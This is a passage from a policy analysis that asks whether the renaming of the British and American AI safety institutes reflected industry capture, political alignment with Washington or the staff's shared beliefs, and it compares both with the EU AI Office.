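Finally, Britain may have wanted to please Washington. If so, its announcement should follow American signals, use language that appealed to the Trump administration and drop subjects the administration disliked. In Paris that week, Vice President JD Vance had said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with Trump. The reference to free speech fits this view, because policing speech had never been a large part of the institute's work, while American conservatives often complained about censorship. Kyle also told Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously".

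A wish to align with Washington probably explains some of the announcement's timing and language, but not the whole change. Britain renamed its institute before the United States did, so Kyle cannot have copied Lutnick. Kyle also kept loss of control among the institute's concerns, though it was not on the new American task list. And the British government was already interested in growth before the Paris summit.

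### What the companies asked Congress to do

Many developers supported the US institute in 2024, when Congress was deciding whether to write it into law and they could have pushed to get rid of it. In April, more than 80 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024).

On 21 October, two weeks before the presidential election, another coalition asked congressional leaders to authorise the US AI Safety Institute by the end of the year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed the letter, which ITI and ARI (2024) organised. The signatories wanted an institute that would test models before release, and they did not object to the word "safety". Congress had two bills to choose from, and the House version, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, already left the word out of its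 title.

This evidence counts against a crude version of the capture argument, that developers wanted the institute to disappear. But the letter's signatories also made an early version of the argument for competitiveness. They warned that without a strong institute, America risked "letting other countries write the rules", and called the institute essential to American innovation and leadership. Seven months later, Lutnick gave CAISI the job of securing American dominance of AI standards.

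The companies may have helped teach politicians to see the institute as a tool of competition. However, consumer advocates, universities and AI safety groups also signed the letter, and the signatories were probably choosing reasons that would appeal to Congress. If the letter influenced Lutnick, it did so by accident, through an argument that many critics of the industry had also endorsed.

Industry support may even have kept the change from going further. In June 2025 MacKenzie attributed the survival of the institute's core mission partly to support from industry groups, along with lawmakers and the public. His organisation had campaigned for the institute, so he had some reason to credit the campaign. But if he was right, closeness to developers helped to save the American institute's safety testing, contrary to the capture argument. Without industry support, Lutnick might have closed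 the institute instead of renaming it.

OpenAI became an even stronger supporter in 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress make CAISI permanent, fund it properly, have its director report to a senior Cabinet member and give it access to secure computers. Once CAISI had enough staff, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release. CAISI would recommend improvements, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that Sam Altman went to Washington that week to ask for more money for government testing and to oppose requiring government approval of new models.

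Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could also release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year on time and developers released 15 models, five would reach the public without a completed evaluation. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. She observes that an institute that keeps updating its standards remains open to influence by "the most technically capable party before it". OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop some of its measurements with developers, and wanted AI researchers to serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. Both proposals would make CAISI more competent and bring it closer to the industry.

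A company can sincerely support an institute and still prefer one that cannot stop its products. OpenAI's proposal would also replace state laws on the same risks, a considerable benefit for a developer in return for more testing. Anthropic, by contrast, proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, according to Khan. This is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide plan for a weak institute.

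OpenAI's position also shifted. By September it was asking Congress to require pre-deployment tests of whether a model behaves as intended, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Such a requirement would be stronger if someone other than the developer judged the results.

We should be cautious about treating companies' praise for CAISI as evidence for or against capture. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the Trump administration had "strengthened" the institute. A month earlier, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. OpenAI needed the government's goodwill, so it had reason to be polite.

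### Britain, the United States and the European Union

The European Union's AI Office depends less on developers' consent than AI safety institutes do. The EU still postponed some of the AI Act's requirements in 2026, including those for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, to help European companies compete.

| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
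| Hiring from developers | Several senior technical staff | Some, including the head of AI safety | Unclear |
| Dependence on developers for access | High, under voluntary agreements | High, though other officials can apply export controls | Lower, because the Commission can demand access and impose fines |
| Change of political leaders before the turn | No, but Labour had taken office seven months earlier | Yes, in January 2025 | No change of Commission president |
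| Outcome | More emphasis on security, with growth as a reason | Security tasks plus explicit competitiveness tasks | Some duties delayed, while the AI Office kept its powers |

The European case shows that a government can turn toward competitiveness even when its AI evaluators have legal powers. But it does not show that the AI Office resisted any better, because the delayed duties mostly concerned how companies use AI. European legislators, not the office's staff, decided on the delay, and companies could have lobbied those legislators without influencing any evaluators.

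Three cases cannot tell us what caused the change. If we add the lack of a founding statute to the three possible causes in the table, and each is either present or absent, they can combine in 16 ways, of which we have seen at most three. Britain and the United States both hired from developers and depended on them, and both institutes changed, as the capture argument predicts. But the United States, which had a new president, changed more, as the political explanation predicts. Rost warned that even his six cases of AI governance could reveal patterns but not causes, because weak institutions and powerful AI systems tended to occur together.

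The cases also influenced one another. If Kyle was responding to Washington, Britain's decision resulted partly from the American election and is not a separate test.

A more useful comparison would be with an institute that had hired nobody from frontier developers and tested only open models, under a government that wanted faster growth. Closeness to developers would look unimportant if that institute's mission changed as quickly as AISI's, but the capture argument would be much stronger if its staff successfully defended their work on bias.

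### A narrower claim

Shared beliefs may have eased the move toward security. Someone who believes that weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control are the gravest dangers will not fight hard to keep a small programme on bias, and may even welcome the chance to concentrate on those dangers. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, endorsed the British change on the day Kyle announced it, saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". The move toward competitiveness, by contrast, came from ministers' growth agenda, which AISI's researchers did not need to believe in to carry on with their work.

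This account fits Britain fairly well, since Kyle kept loss of control, the subject that worries the safety community most. It fits the United States less well. Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks" included cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons but not loss of control. If the beliefs of Christiano and his colleagues had shaped the new mission, we would expect the list to include it. OpenAI later asked that CAISI study loss of control and the use of AI to build better AI, so on these subjects the administration's stated mission was narrower than the one a leading developer wanted.

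Politicians made competitiveness an official task, but companies and campaigners had already used it to argue for the institute.

Staff have said little publicly, so the main evidence is who stayed. At AISI, Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, who had both worked at OpenAI, stayed after it was renamed. So did Chris Summerfield, who had joined to lead work on AI's effects on society and later became research director. His career does not suggest that AISI purged people interested in social harms. In the United States, Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, 13 months after Lutnick's announcement, according to Transformer. He could presumably have earned far more at a developer, so he probably still found the work worthwhile, though this does not show what he thought of CAISI's commercial tasks.

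The departures are harder to interpret. Elizabeth Kelly left the American institute nearly four months before Lutnick renamed it, so she was not protesting his announcement. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) mentions departures from CAISI but gives neither numbers nor reasons.

Hogarth's endorsement is more informative because he has been willing to criticise the government. When Burnham broke up the institute's parent department in 2026, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. He probably meant what he said in 2025 as well. Cognitive capture could explain a sincere endorsement, but a simpler possibility is that he had always thought security was the institute's main job.

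Records of departures could help separate these explanations. Suppose that 30 of AISI's staff had come from developers and 30 had studied social harms elsewhere. If three of the former developer employees and 12 of the social harms researchers left within a year of the renaming, the change evidently suited the former developer employees better. Some of the researchers might have left only because their projects had ended, so we would also want to know whether anyone had tried to save those projects.

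AISI's researchers had more power to resist than most civil servants. Many could have earned several times as much at a developer, and Kyle would have struggled to replace them. If 20 of them had threatened to leave over the work on bias, he might have kept it. They seem not to have tried, which somewhat supports the claim that shared beliefs eased the change in Britain. But Kyle was asking them to give up very little, and people rarely resign over a new name. His officials presumably consulted the institute's leaders before he spoke in Munich. If the government published the leaders' advice, we could see whether they defended the work on bias or suggested dropping it.
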